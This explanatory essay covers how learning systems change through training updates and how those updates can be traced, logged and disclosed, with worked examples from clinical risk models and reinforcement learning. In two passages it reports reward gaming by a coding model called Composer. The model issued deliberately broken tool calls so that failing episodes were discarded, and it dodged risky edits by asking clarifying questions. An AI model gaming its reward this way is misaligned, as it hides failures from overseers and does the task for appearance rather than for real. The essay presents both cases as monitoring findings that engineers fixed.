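# Traceability of machine learning updates, logging, and continuous human supervision

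## How does a learning system change?

A learning system is a computer system whose behaviour changes in response to data or feedback, during development or while in use. Credit-scoring models and chatbots can both be learning systems. Such a system is traceable if people can find out what changed in it, what caused the change and who allowed it. Continuous human supervision means that people can see what a learning process is doing while it runs and can stop it in time to limit harm. Programmers change ordinary software by editing its text, and anyone can compare the old text with the new, but most of a learning system's behaviour depends on numbers that nobody wrote.

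### Weights and the gradient step

Most large learning systems today are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers show the network examples instead of writing instructions for the task. When the network makes mistakes, the training program adjusts the weights. Any change to the weights is an update, whether it comes from a single training step or a complete retraining.

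To adjust the weights, the program needs a measure of error, the loss. For each weight it computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. It then moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number, usually chosen by the developers, that sets the size of the step.

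Suppose a model has one weight and predicts an output by multiplying the input by that weight. The weight is 2, and a training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. The model predicts 4. The squared-error loss is (4 − 6)² = 4, and its gradient is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 2 − 0.05 × (−8) = 2.4. The prediction rises to 4.8 and the loss falls to 1.44. A learning rate of 0.3 would have raised the weight to 4.4, well past the ideal value of 3, and the loss to 7.84.

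A second example has input 1 and correct output 1. A step on it, again at a learning rate of 0.05, lowers the weight from 2.4 to 2.26 and brings the loss on the first example back up to about 2.19. If the two examples had come in the opposite order, the weight would have ended at 2.34. The result therefore depends on the starting weight, the examples, their order and the learning rate, and nobody could work out any of these from the final weight alone.

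Large models do the same arithmetic on billions of weights at once, usually averaging over a batch of examples at each step. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for instance, has 16 billion weights. Large models can also have setbacks like the one on the first example. When later training badly damages an ability the model already had, researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An average score can hide such damage. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, an online textbook chapter, gives an invented case in which a model's average over three abilities rises from 65% to 76% while one of the three drops from 85% to 70%.

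A run is one continuous training process that turns a starting model into a new one over many steps. Along the way, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, and usually of the training program's state, at one step. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of openly released language models, includes 386 checkpoints, most of them 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) apart. Anyone can resume training from any of them. The weights change many times between checkpoints, and nobody saved those values, so the project also published the order of the training data, which outsiders can use to regenerate the data behind any step.

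### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Developers usually build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often instructions paired with good answers. Recent coding models add a stage between the two, called midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes it as training on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of models using tools, which pretraining text mostly lacks. The Instella-MoE developers released checkpoints from six stages, so others can test the model after each one to narrow down where a behaviour first appeared.

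The last stage is often reinforcement learning, which doesn't require anyone to supply the right output. The model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempt is called an episode, and its score is called the reward.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives an example from a code editor whose model suggests the programmer's next edit. The model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The company's real reward is more complicated, but there too no rule in the software states the threshold, and an engineer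 who altered a reward value would change how often the editor shows suggestions.

Models that work through hard problems write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) describes a common way to train them. The model produces several responses to one question, and each gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct response gets a weighting of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the whole correct response more probable, including its reasoning. Since the reward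 depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess after faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

This kind of training can produce behaviour that nobody specified. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model trained this way, came to spend longer on problems by re-examining its first approach. Someone tracing the origin of that habit would find no instruction to do so, only a reward for correct answers.

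### Four rhythms of change

Some models never change after release. The FDA, the US medical regulator, calls a model locked if it always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. Chatbots fit this definition loosely, since many pick their words partly at random even when their weights are fixed. The FDA noted in an early discussion paper that the learning software it had cleared for medical use was typically locked before sale. For a locked model, the useful records are a copy of the exact weights, the tests they passed, and a log of which version was in service when. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep a model locked. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback of updating a released model is that it loses its certification, because every benchmark report, safety review and outside sign-off refers to one specific set of weights.

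Other systems retrain on a schedule. *Lecture 6* (Tobin, Le and Rachakonda, 2022) suggests starting with weekly retraining on the past month's data. The team logs what the system does in use, selects and labels examples, retrains the model, tests it offline and deploys it. Each step produces something to keep: the selected examples, the event that triggered the retraining, the settings, the test scores and the name of whoever signed off. Each retraining also risks using new data that are corrupt, unrepresentative or planted by an attacker.

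A company may not be able to keep all its training data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied maintenance data from the German manufacturer Bosch that covered 25 product configurations over five years. The model has to learn each new configuration without forgetting the older ones still in operation. Meanwhile, the machines produce more sensor data than a factory can sensibly store. Methods designed for this problem cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. But if a company has deleted the old data, nobody can later retrain the model from scratch to check how it was trained.

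Learning in use is much faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding model that Cursor, the company behind the editor above, updates as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with users, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the new checkpoint before releasing it. For the model that suggests edits, Jackson and colleagues report that rolling out a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas most providers released a new model every few months. The updates are frequent because the method works best when the data come from the same version of the model that is being updated. A supervisor would want to know which checkpoint handled each request, how the user reacted and what reward followed.

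Knowing what the training program discarded would also help. Composer's engineers at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). The model learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures then never reduced its reward. A log of only the examples used in training would not have shown the cause, because it would have omitted the discarded examples.

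The fourth rhythm is the long development run in which the model acts through tools and can do damage before it is released. *Sandman* (2026) describes a typical episode. The model receives a report of a software fault and a copy of the code inside a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the rest of the system. It runs commands and edits files over many turns. When it stops, the training program extracts the changes, applies them in a separate sandbox and runs tests, which produce the reward. Other episodes continue in the meantime, so the model can be updated while some of them are only half finished.

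Even a modest training run quickly produces many records. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), where the model plans actions for robots, each round covered 64 starting situations with six attempts at each, or 384 episodes. Six rounds produced 2,304 episodes, 26,052 model responses selected for training and 206 weight updates. The researchers ran nine rounds but chose the checkpoint after the sixth, using a separate set of test situations, and that choice is also part of the model's history.

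Settings that seem purely administrative can also affect a model's weights. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) documents a training run of about 46 hours, including the exact versions of its code, the memory available to each sandbox and a limit of 30 minutes per attempt. An attempt that ran out of time or memory earned zero reward, so higher limits could have changed which behaviour was rewarded.

The transcript of an episode may not be enough to reconstruct it, because commands change files and running programs, and these changes affect what the model does next. *Belayer* (2026) therefore treats the state of the sandbox as part of the episode, alongside the logged text. The text can also be wrong. *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists several ways the tokens used for training can differ from those the model produced. For example, software may silently rewrite earlier turns when it reformats a growing conversation.

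### Changes that leave the weights alone

A system's behavior can change even when its weights do not. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the components around a model that now provide some of its abilities: stored memories, libraries of reusable skills, and the prompts and rule files that govern its behavior. New documents in a search index also lead to new answers. None of these changes is an update in the sense above, and a log that records only weights would miss them.

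Changes made outside the weights are often easier to inspect. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of giving a model a new fact: training on it, or placing it in the prompt of the unchanged model. A supervisor can read and delete a sentence in the prompt, whereas training stores the same fact as slight changes to a great many numbers. The boundary between the two kinds of change is not fixed, because some methods described by Hou and colleagues first build up skills in an external library and later train them into the weights.

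### Feedback loops

A system that retrains on its own results can also create a feedback loop, in which its predictions affect its surroundings and thereby change the data for later training (*When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2026). Lending is a standard example, and one of several in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023). A lender finds out whether people repay only if it grants them a loan. Suppose its first model, trained on a small, unrepresentative sample, mistakenly rates self-employed applicants as poor risks. The lender turns them away, so next year's data contain no repayments by self-employed people, and the retrained model has no evidence to correct the mistake. The error would persist even if the lender's logs were complete and accurate, because the missing repayments never took place.

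Feedback can also reduce a bias, as Pagan and colleagues found. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining a deployed model on data shaped by its own past outputs can make it more useful and more biased at the same time, so a better score does not rule out harm. Reinforcement learning is a feedback loop by design, because the model generates the episodes it trains on. In all these cases, the history of an update has to include the model version that helped produce the update's training data.

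### What a supervisor may want

A second incident with Composer shows that knowing what happened, knowing why, and intervening are separate aims for a supervisor. Part of the model's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The rate of editing began to fall. Jackson and colleagues noticed the fall through monitoring, traced it to a quirk in the reward function, and rewrote the function, after which editing stabilised. A team can achieve one of these aims and fail at the next. A chart may show the decline but not its cause, and with a new checkpoint every five hours, a correct explanation that takes two days may come nine or ten versions too late.

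## What does it mean for a learning process to be traceable?

When Composer's rate of editing fell, its engineers found the cause by connecting a line on a chart to a reward function. Software engineers have long called this kind of connection traceability. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) cites the international standard on software life cycles, which defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish a relationship between two or more items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it.

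Learning systems need a broader definition of traceability because much of what matters in them does not come from a written requirement. Colantonio's encyclopedia entry *Traceability*, which draws on the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, includes the data, processes, artefacts and people involved in a model's whole life, and extends the idea to monitoring after release. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) adds that people should be able to establish what a system was created for, as well as how it worked and how its developers created it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artefacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time.

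Together, these suggest that a learning process is traceable if people can reconstruct the history of any update well enough to answer their questions about it. This standard follows *When is logging sufficient* (2025), a digital forensics paper that judges a log by whether investigators can use it to answer their questions. Traceability also depends on who is investigating. Azarang cites a study of nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host models for others. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one documented, though the companies themselves may well have known.

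### Five questions

People who ask for traceability may want an answer to any of these questions:

1. Lineage: which data, code, settings and earlier models went into this model?
2. Replay: can someone run the process again from its records and get the same model?
3. Attribution: which training examples or rewards caused a given behaviour?
4. Authorisation: who allowed the change, and why?
5. Understanding: can the people who use the system, or live with its decisions, make sense of the change?

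Lineage has an established literature. *Decision Provenance* (2018), for instance, proposed tracing the chain of inputs to a decision and the decision's effects across all the systems involved. Good lineage does not guarantee understanding. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of a social network's recommendation software, notes that research on users looks at whether they understand why they see an item, which is separate from where the information came from.

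Azarang treats a deployed version as authorised only if the approval covers that version, comes from someone entitled to give it, has the right scope and was given in the right order relative to the evidence. Azarang describes a software pipeline that approved a release based on fourteen evidence records, in all of which the field identifying the system was empty. The tests may have been sound, but the records did not show what had been tested. An approval could also meet all four conditions even if the approver barely read the evidence, because Azarang's test does not check for this.

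### One patient, two answers

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to estimate the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, and doctors monitor patients more closely if their estimated risk is 10% or higher. In May the model estimates one patient's risk at 12%. In June the hospital retrains the model on the latest data, and it estimates 7% from the same record. Published studies show how easily this could happen.

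The hospital has kept the training data, code, settings and earlier model, so it can trace this version's lineage in minutes. A clinical committee authorised this exact version before release because a new laboratory test had changed the incoming data.

An engineer then repeats the June training with the same data and settings, and gets a model that puts the patient at 11%. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, list the usual reasons for such differences: training starts from random weights and draws random batches of examples, and the hardware may finish parallel tasks in a different order each time. They trained models ten times on the same Stanford hospital records, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. Overall performance stayed stable, but the ranking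 of patients by risk changed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, average agreement among the neural networks that predicted diabetes admissions was 0.59, against 0.91 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. Diabetes was the extreme case, with 701 admissions among about five million predictions. For emergency admissions, which were far more common, the networks' agreement was 0.93.

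If the seed were saved and the hardware controlled, the engineer might replay the update and get 7% every time, but the doctor still would not know why 12% had become 7%. The new data may have caused the change, but so may a different random seed. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained each of their models 100 times, either on fresh samples of the data or on the same data with new seeds. In the neural networks, changing only the seed could shift a person's estimated risk about as much as using a fresh sample did. Comparing overall scores would not have revealed this, because every type of model averaged between 74.0% and 74.1% accuracy on a simulated task with 5,000 training examples.

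Miller and Blume also measure a flip rate, the share of all pairs of retrained models that put the same patient on opposite sides of the threshold. If 30 of 100 models put the patient at 10% or above and 70 put the patient below, then 30 × 70 = 2,100 of the 4,950 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 42%. For such a patient, the claim that the new data changed the answer would be little better than a guess. To support it, the hospital would have to retrain both the May and June versions many times and compare the two sets of estimates.

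Small data sets make predictions less stable, even for simpler models. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) built 500 regression models, each from a different resampling of the same heart-attack data. With the full 40,830 patients, someone whose original estimate was 20% got estimates between 15% and 25% across the models. With only 500 patients, the range was about 0% to 80%. A hospital that retrains a model on a few hundred of its own cases should expect some patients' recommendations to reverse.

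As for understanding, the doctor sees "7%" on a screen and has no reason to suspect that it would have been 12% a month earlier. The hospital has answered the lineage and authorisation questions but not the other three. Another hospital could have the opposite problem, with a paper scoring card that every doctor understands but no record of who approved its last revision.

### Reproducibility, accountability and explanation

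Reproducibility is easily confused with traceability, partly because people also use it to mean replay. *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research* defines traceability as an unbroken chain of transformations from the capture of the data to the finding. It defines replicability, which is close to replay, as repeating the work with the same tools on the original data, and reproducibility as confirming the result independently on new data. The June model could fail an exact replay even if its main finding, perhaps that low blood pressure predicts death, held up at every other hospital. An exact replay would repeat any mistake in the original.

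Accountability needs more than records. According to Ojewale and colleagues, it requires identifiable people, some way to question them and the possibility of consequences, with records supporting all three. If nobody at the hospital has the power to question the company that supplied the model, even perfect records will not make that company accountable.

Explaining a single output is also different from tracing a learning process. Many tools estimate which parts of an input most influenced a prediction, and one might indicate that the patient's age lowered the June estimate. Even if that is true, the doctor could still be puzzled about why the estimate changed from May, when the patient was the same age.

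### Update opacity

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the doctor's difficulty update opacity. It occurs when experts "cannot, upon inspection, say why" the current version of a model generally predicts a different output from the same input than an earlier version did. Hatherley distinguishes it from training opacity, where experts cannot tell how the data produced the weights, and treats it as a special case of inference opacity, where they cannot tell why a model gives a particular output. Unlike inference opacity, which concerns one version at one time, update opacity always involves at least two versions.

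The hospital could run an explanation tool on both versions and compare the results, which is roughly what Hatherley calls a bi-factual explanation. But such tools only approximate a model's reasoning, so an apparent difference between May and June might come from the tool rather than the model.

Update opacity matters most to experienced users, because they have learned when to trust the system and an update can make that knowledge out of date without their noticing. Hatherley cites experiments in which updates sharply reduced the joint performance of people and models until the people readjusted. A doctor also cannot assume that the newer answer is better, since an update that improves a model's average performance can make it worse for some patients.

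One objection is that human experts and clinical guidelines also change, often without explanation. Hatherley accepts that these changes also do harm, as when frequent unexplained changes to advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind, a small update can alter a model's answers drastically, and one model may influence millions of decisions. The point about scale seems the strongest, because a colleague's explanation may also be inaccurate.

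Developers can reduce the problem by making updates more compatible. A compatibility score is the fraction of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right about 900 of 1,000 patients and the new one is right about 920, including 855 of the original 900. Accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%, but compatibility is 95% because the new version is wrong about 45 patients the old one got right. Developers who insist on higher compatibility usually give up some of the gain in accuracy. Calculating the score also requires knowing the right answer, which is difficult for conditions like sepsis that have no universally accepted test.

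### When to tell users about an update

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) relax the original definition slightly. They argue that users need to understand an update well enough to identify what explains the difference, communicate it and act on it, but do not need a complete causal account.

They identify three ways in which users can lack that understanding. There may be no usable record of the change. A record may exist but be buried in technical documents, held by another department, or impossible to find in the few minutes before a decision. Or users may have the record but be unable to use it because it is too technical, too detailed or too abstract. Better logging fixes only the first problem. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital whose safety team suspects that a note-drafting assistant has contributed to missed follow-ups. The team's main problem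 is access, because the evidence is scattered across the supplier's documentation, the settings of the records system and email threads.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold for notifying users of changes to a model. If Composer's users were notified of every update, at one every five hours, they would get about five notices a day and soon stop reading them. If they were never notified, they would rely on their experience with earlier versions, which may no longer apply. Stopping updates would leave the model outdated as the world changes.

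The provider first chooses a set of measures, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight, and divides the possible results into broad levels. An update that moves the system to a different level calls for a formal response, which may be a reassessment or a return to an earlier version. The disclosure rule covers updates that stay within a level:

disclose the update if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

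Here m(t₀) is the list of results when the system first went into use, m(tᵢ) is the list after update i, Δ is a measure of the distance between them, and ε is the threshold. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute differences.

Their medical example is a system for stroke emergencies that recommends treating a patient on the spot, transferring the patient to a specialist centre, or monitoring. After eight months, an upgrade to the hospitals' scanners alters the images, and the provider retrains the model on newer cases. Average performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and its recommendations for borderline cases flip more often.

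As an invented example, suppose the provider tracks overall accuracy, which rises from 0.92 to 0.93, and the transfer rate for patients over 75, which rises from 0.30 to 0.38. The distance is 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09, which exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the provider must disclose the update. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short banner in the doctors' interface, warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. Doctors could open a comparison with one click, and auditors would have a fuller record.

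They also consider who would be responsible for an undisclosed update. Four days after the change, a junior doctor who doesn't know about it sends a patient for monitoring instead of to the specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can prove the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can prove it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that this doctor knew about the change. Under the proposed rule, the provider would either have sent a notice, which the hospital would have acknowledged, or have documented its decision not to send one. This makes responsibility clearer, but a doctor's tap on a banner during a night shift is weak evidence that they understood the change, and it could shift the blame onto them.

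### Who sets the threshold, and what slips under it?

Ferrario and Hatherley acknowledge that no single method determines the right measures or thresholds. They leave the choice to providers and deployers, who must justify it for each system and document their reasons. The provider classifies each update and has some reason not to announce it, because notices may worry customers and prompt questions. Hospital staff are better placed to know which changes would disrupt their work. It seems sensible to give them a say in the threshold and to have someone independent review a sample of the unannounced updates.

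The choice of measures matters at least as much as the threshold. If the stroke system's provider tracked only overall accuracy, the distance would be 0.01 and nobody would be notified about the elderly patients. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of measure mattered in a similar way at two German hospitals, where the models stayed fixed but the patients and clinical practice changed. A standard measure of how well the models ranked patients by risk showed no significant change over the years, but calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, shifted for sepsis and delirium. A rule that used calibration might have triggered a notice where one that used only the ranking measure would not. That notice might have been unnecessary, since further analysis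 showed no change in the models' clinical usefulness.

Comparing updates only with a fixed baseline can also miss large changes between consecutive versions. Suppose one update raises the transfer rate from 0.30 to 0.34 and the next lowers it to 0.26. Each result is 0.04 from the baseline, so neither triggers a notice, yet the doctors see a drop of 0.08. A return from 0.38 to 0.30 would also go unannounced, even if staff had spent months getting used to 0.38. The provider could catch both changes by comparing each update with the version it replaces as well as with the original.

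Group averages can also hide individual reversals. A retrained network might flip the recommendations for hundreds of patients in each direction and leave every average unchanged, so the heart patient's move from 12% to 7% could go unnoticed. The share of patients whose recommendation changed between versions would be a useful additional measure. The rule is still a proposal, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave to future research the question of how different kinds of notice affect how people use these systems.

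### Can a complete record explain anything?

A more basic doubt is whether even a complete record of training would let anyone explain what a model learned. Suppose a laboratory saved every change to every weight. For a model with 16 billion weights, like the one mentioned earlier, a run of only 1,000 steps would produce 16 trillion numbers. Anyone could look up any of them, but probably nobody could work out from them why the model had learned a particular behavior.

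In the best reply, *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that people who call a system incomprehensible are looking too closely at its mechanism. They can understand it by examining its goals and its designers' choices and assumptions, and by testing what it does in the world. Those who deploy a system have judged it fit for some purpose, and others can examine their reasons. On this view, policy should require developers to disclose their assumptions, choices and reasons for thinking the system adequate, rather than explain every output.

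Composer's history partly supports Kroll, since the fall in editing came from a reward function that people wrote. The designers' choices explain much less about DeepSeek-R1-Zero's habit of re-examining its first approach, because a reward for correct answers was compatible with many other habits.

The doubt therefore mainly affects attribution. It also affects understanding when users need to know the cause of a change, not just receive a warning that one has occurred. It does not affect lineage, replay or authorisation, because people can identify a version, rerun its training and find out who approved it without interpreting the weights. The difficulty is not limited to neural networks. *When is logging sufficient* identifies causal information as the crucial thing missing from conventional computer logs too.

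## What must be logged to reconstruct an update?

A training step is a calculation, so anyone who has all its inputs can repeat it. Keeping the inputs usually takes far less space than storing every result. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed an early list of the inputs needed for an exact repeat, and argued that organisations should agree on a standard list.

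### The inputs to a replay

To replay an update exactly, an engineer needs:

- the starting checkpoint, including the state of the optimizer (the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes to the weights)
- the code, and the version of every library and driver it ran on
- the settings, such as the learning rate at each step
- the exact data, and the order in which the program used them
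- the random seeds
- the type and number of processors, and how the program divided the work among them
- every manual intervention, such as a restart or a setting changed halfway

*Statement 25* of an Australian government standard suggests that agencies track each model's dataset version, algorithm, settings and software tools. These records would help agencies trace a model's lineage and return to an earlier model, but replaying the training would also require the data order and random seeds.

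The log must include the optimizer's state, which people often forget. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of the next step. Two models with identical weights but different averages would usually have different weights after the next update.

Abdullah X tested how small the rest of the record can be in *Unlearning at Scale* (2025). Training programs often split each batch into microbatches small enough to fit on a graphics processor (GPU). For each microbatch, X's system writes a 32-byte entry containing the seed, the learning rate, the step number, the number of examples, a flag that marks the end of a batch, and two codes for detecting errors. A separate file lists the examples in order. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the two files took up 4.1 MB, or 0.037% of the size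 of one checkpoint. Replaying all 1,266 updates reproduced every weight and the optimizer's state exactly.

The replay took about 53 minutes, as long as the original training. It ran on a single GPU with the same software. It also shared most of its code with the original run, so a bug in that code would have affected both. X also warns that a developer generally cannot add this guarantee to a model trained without the log.

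The same experiments show why the order and grouping of the data matter. Once a company deletes some of its training examples, perhaps at a customer's request, it can no longer replay the original update. X's system replaces each deleted example with a dummy example that has zero weight and leaves everything else unchanged. X also tested two other methods on a smaller model. One removed the deleted examples from their microbatches, and the other repacked the remaining examples to close the gaps. Neither ever produced the same weights as the dummy-example method, even though all three trained on the same remaining examples.

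Manual and automatic interventions can be just as important to log. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) documents a language model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained on 48 GPUs for about four weeks. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each resumed from a saved checkpoint. An automatic rule also skipped five updates whenever the gradient grew unusually large. This happened twice, so the program skipped 10 of its 80,957 updates. Someone who replayed the run without that rule would apply ten updates that the original skipped and end up with a different model.

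Restarts can also change the data order. In a conventional training program, the batches depend on how many processors share the work, so a run that resumes on fewer processors may use different batches even with the same seed. OPEN-1B's engineers avoided this by computing one fixed sequence from the seed and the list of data files before dividing it among the processors.

### What reinforcement learning adds

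In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so a list of example identifiers is not enough to reconstruct an update. An engineer could in principle regenerate the episodes from the saved weights, but saving the episodes is much simpler. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the requirements for an exact repeat, which include the checkpoint, the prompt, the random state, the driver versions, the GPU arrangement, the contents of the server's cache and the other requests in the same batch. Even with all of these, the regenerated episodes might not match the originals exactly.

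For each episode, a useful record would include:

- the task and the version of the environment, with its files, tools and limits on time and memory
- the exact tokens the model produced, the responses from its tools, and the version of the weights behind each part
- the version of each grader, the exact text it received and its raw score
- the final reward, and whether the training program used the episode or discarded it

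The version of the weights that generated an episode can be hard to work out afterwards. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a system that trains the model on one machine and generates episodes on others. The training program changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and sends each new adapter to the other machines through shared storage. Each machine uses the old adapter until it loads the new one, so the time of an episode doesn't reliably identify the weights that produced it.

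Logging the grader's exact input matters because software may pass the grader the wrong text. Suppose a program cuts off the end of a long answer before the grader sees it, and the grader marks the answer as incomplete. The transcript would still show the full answer, and the score would look like strict grading. An investigator would need a copy of what the grader received to find the fault.

One wrong score can also affect other episodes. The training method described earlier compares each response with others to the same question. If only one of four responses is correct, it gets a weighting of about +1.73. If the grader wrongly accepts a second response, the average reward and the standard deviation both rise to 0.5, and the correct response's weighting falls to +1. An investigator therefore needs the whole group's scores to explain how strongly any one response influenced the model's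 weights.

### How much storage would this take?

Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 billion weights for 100,000 steps, using 1,024 examples per step. If each weight and its two running averages take 4 bytes apiece, the full state takes 12 bytes per weight. The table also includes a reinforcement learning step with 1,000 episodes of 20,000 tokens each.

| Record | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
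| One full state | 7 billion × 12 bytes | 84 GB |
| Full state at every step | 84 GB × 100,000 | 8.4 PB (8.4 million GB) |
| Full state at every thousandth step | 84 GB × 100 | 8.4 TB (8,400 GB) |
| Identifiers of all examples used | 1,024 × 100,000 × 8 bytes | 0.8 GB |
| Episode tokens for one reinforcement learning step | 1,000 × 20,000 × 4 bytes | 80 MB |

Saving every thousandth state and all the identifiers takes about a thousandth of the space needed to save every state. An investigator interested in step 54,321 could load the state from step 54,000 and replay 321 steps. Saving fewer states means more computing for the investigator, who may have to replay up to 999 steps.

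The identifiers are useless without the data they refer to. OPEN-1B's dataset has about 450 billion tokens, which would take 1.8 TB at 4 bytes each. Its developers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, about 810 in all. The weights take 2 bytes each and the running averages 4 bytes each, so a checkpoint with both is about 16 GB and the full set is about 13 TB.

Episodes take up more space than identifiers, but the total is still manageable. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) cites Beam, a model that Reflection trained with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, generating more than 100 million episodes. If each episode had 20,000 tokens, the text would take up about 8 TB, which would cost little to store compared with the cost of the GPUs.

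The sandboxes could be a bigger problem, because snapshots of 1 GB each for 100 million episodes would take up 100 PB. A laboratory would probably have to save the starting environment once, log the commands run in each episode, and take full snapshots of only a sample. It would then be unable to reconstruct some episodes exactly, particularly if the commands fetched outside material that later changed.

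### Why the same inputs can give different weights

Even a complete record may not be enough, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, on a calculator that keeps only three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

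Floating-point numbers, which computers use for this arithmetic, behave the same way, usually with more digits. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and then combines the partial results. If it combines them in the order they arrive, the total can vary slightly between runs. The difference carries into the weights, which affect the next gradient, and so on. Over a long run, a difference in the last digit can grow large enough to change some of the model's answers.

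Moving to different hardware creates more differences. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where the same machine always gives the same result, from reproducibility, where different kinds of machine also give that result. One chip may multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while another uses two operations and rounds twice. Different chips can also produce different random numbers from the same seed.

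On a single type of hardware, engineers can remove the variation between runs by fixing the order of every sum, but the processors then have to wait for one another. *DASH* (2026) examined attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to others. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, computing the gradients deterministically could cut throughput by up to 37.9%. A better schedule for the additions made the deterministic calculation up to 1.28 times faster.

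The slowdown from determinism has since shrunk further. *FoldAttention* (2026) describes a way to add gradients so that their order doesn't affect the total. Using this method, the time for a full training step on a model with a billion weights was within 0.5% of that for the ordinary, nondeterministic version. Three separate runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights. Determinism may now add almost no training time on one kind of hardware, though the model was fairly small and the runs were short.

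Getting the same result on different hardware takes more work and makes computation much slower. Besides fixing the order of every sum, OPEN-1B's engineers had to make every chip multiply and add in two separate operations, and compute each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. On 48 GPUs, OPEN-1B's software processed about 217,500 tokens a second, roughly a fifth of the 1,136,000 processed by an ordinary version of the same model. This comparison favors OPEN-1B, because it did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers while the ordinary version used 16-bit ones. When both used 16 bits, the ordinary version was almost nine times as fast.

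Determinism on one kind of hardware is probably enough for an internal investigation, as long as the developer keeps some of the original machines and software, but outsiders may have neither. A developer that cannot make its training deterministic can still save checkpoints more often, so that rounding differences build up over fewer steps.

### Recording decisions

Even a perfect replay would not explain why people made their choices. In an earlier attempt to train OPEN-1B, the gradients began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens. The engineers found that a fault in the attention code was zeroing the gradients in one part of the model, and that another component had been growing to compensate. They fixed the code and removed that component as a precaution. Anyone who replays the released run will get a model without the component, but will have to read the engineers' account to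 learn why it was removed.

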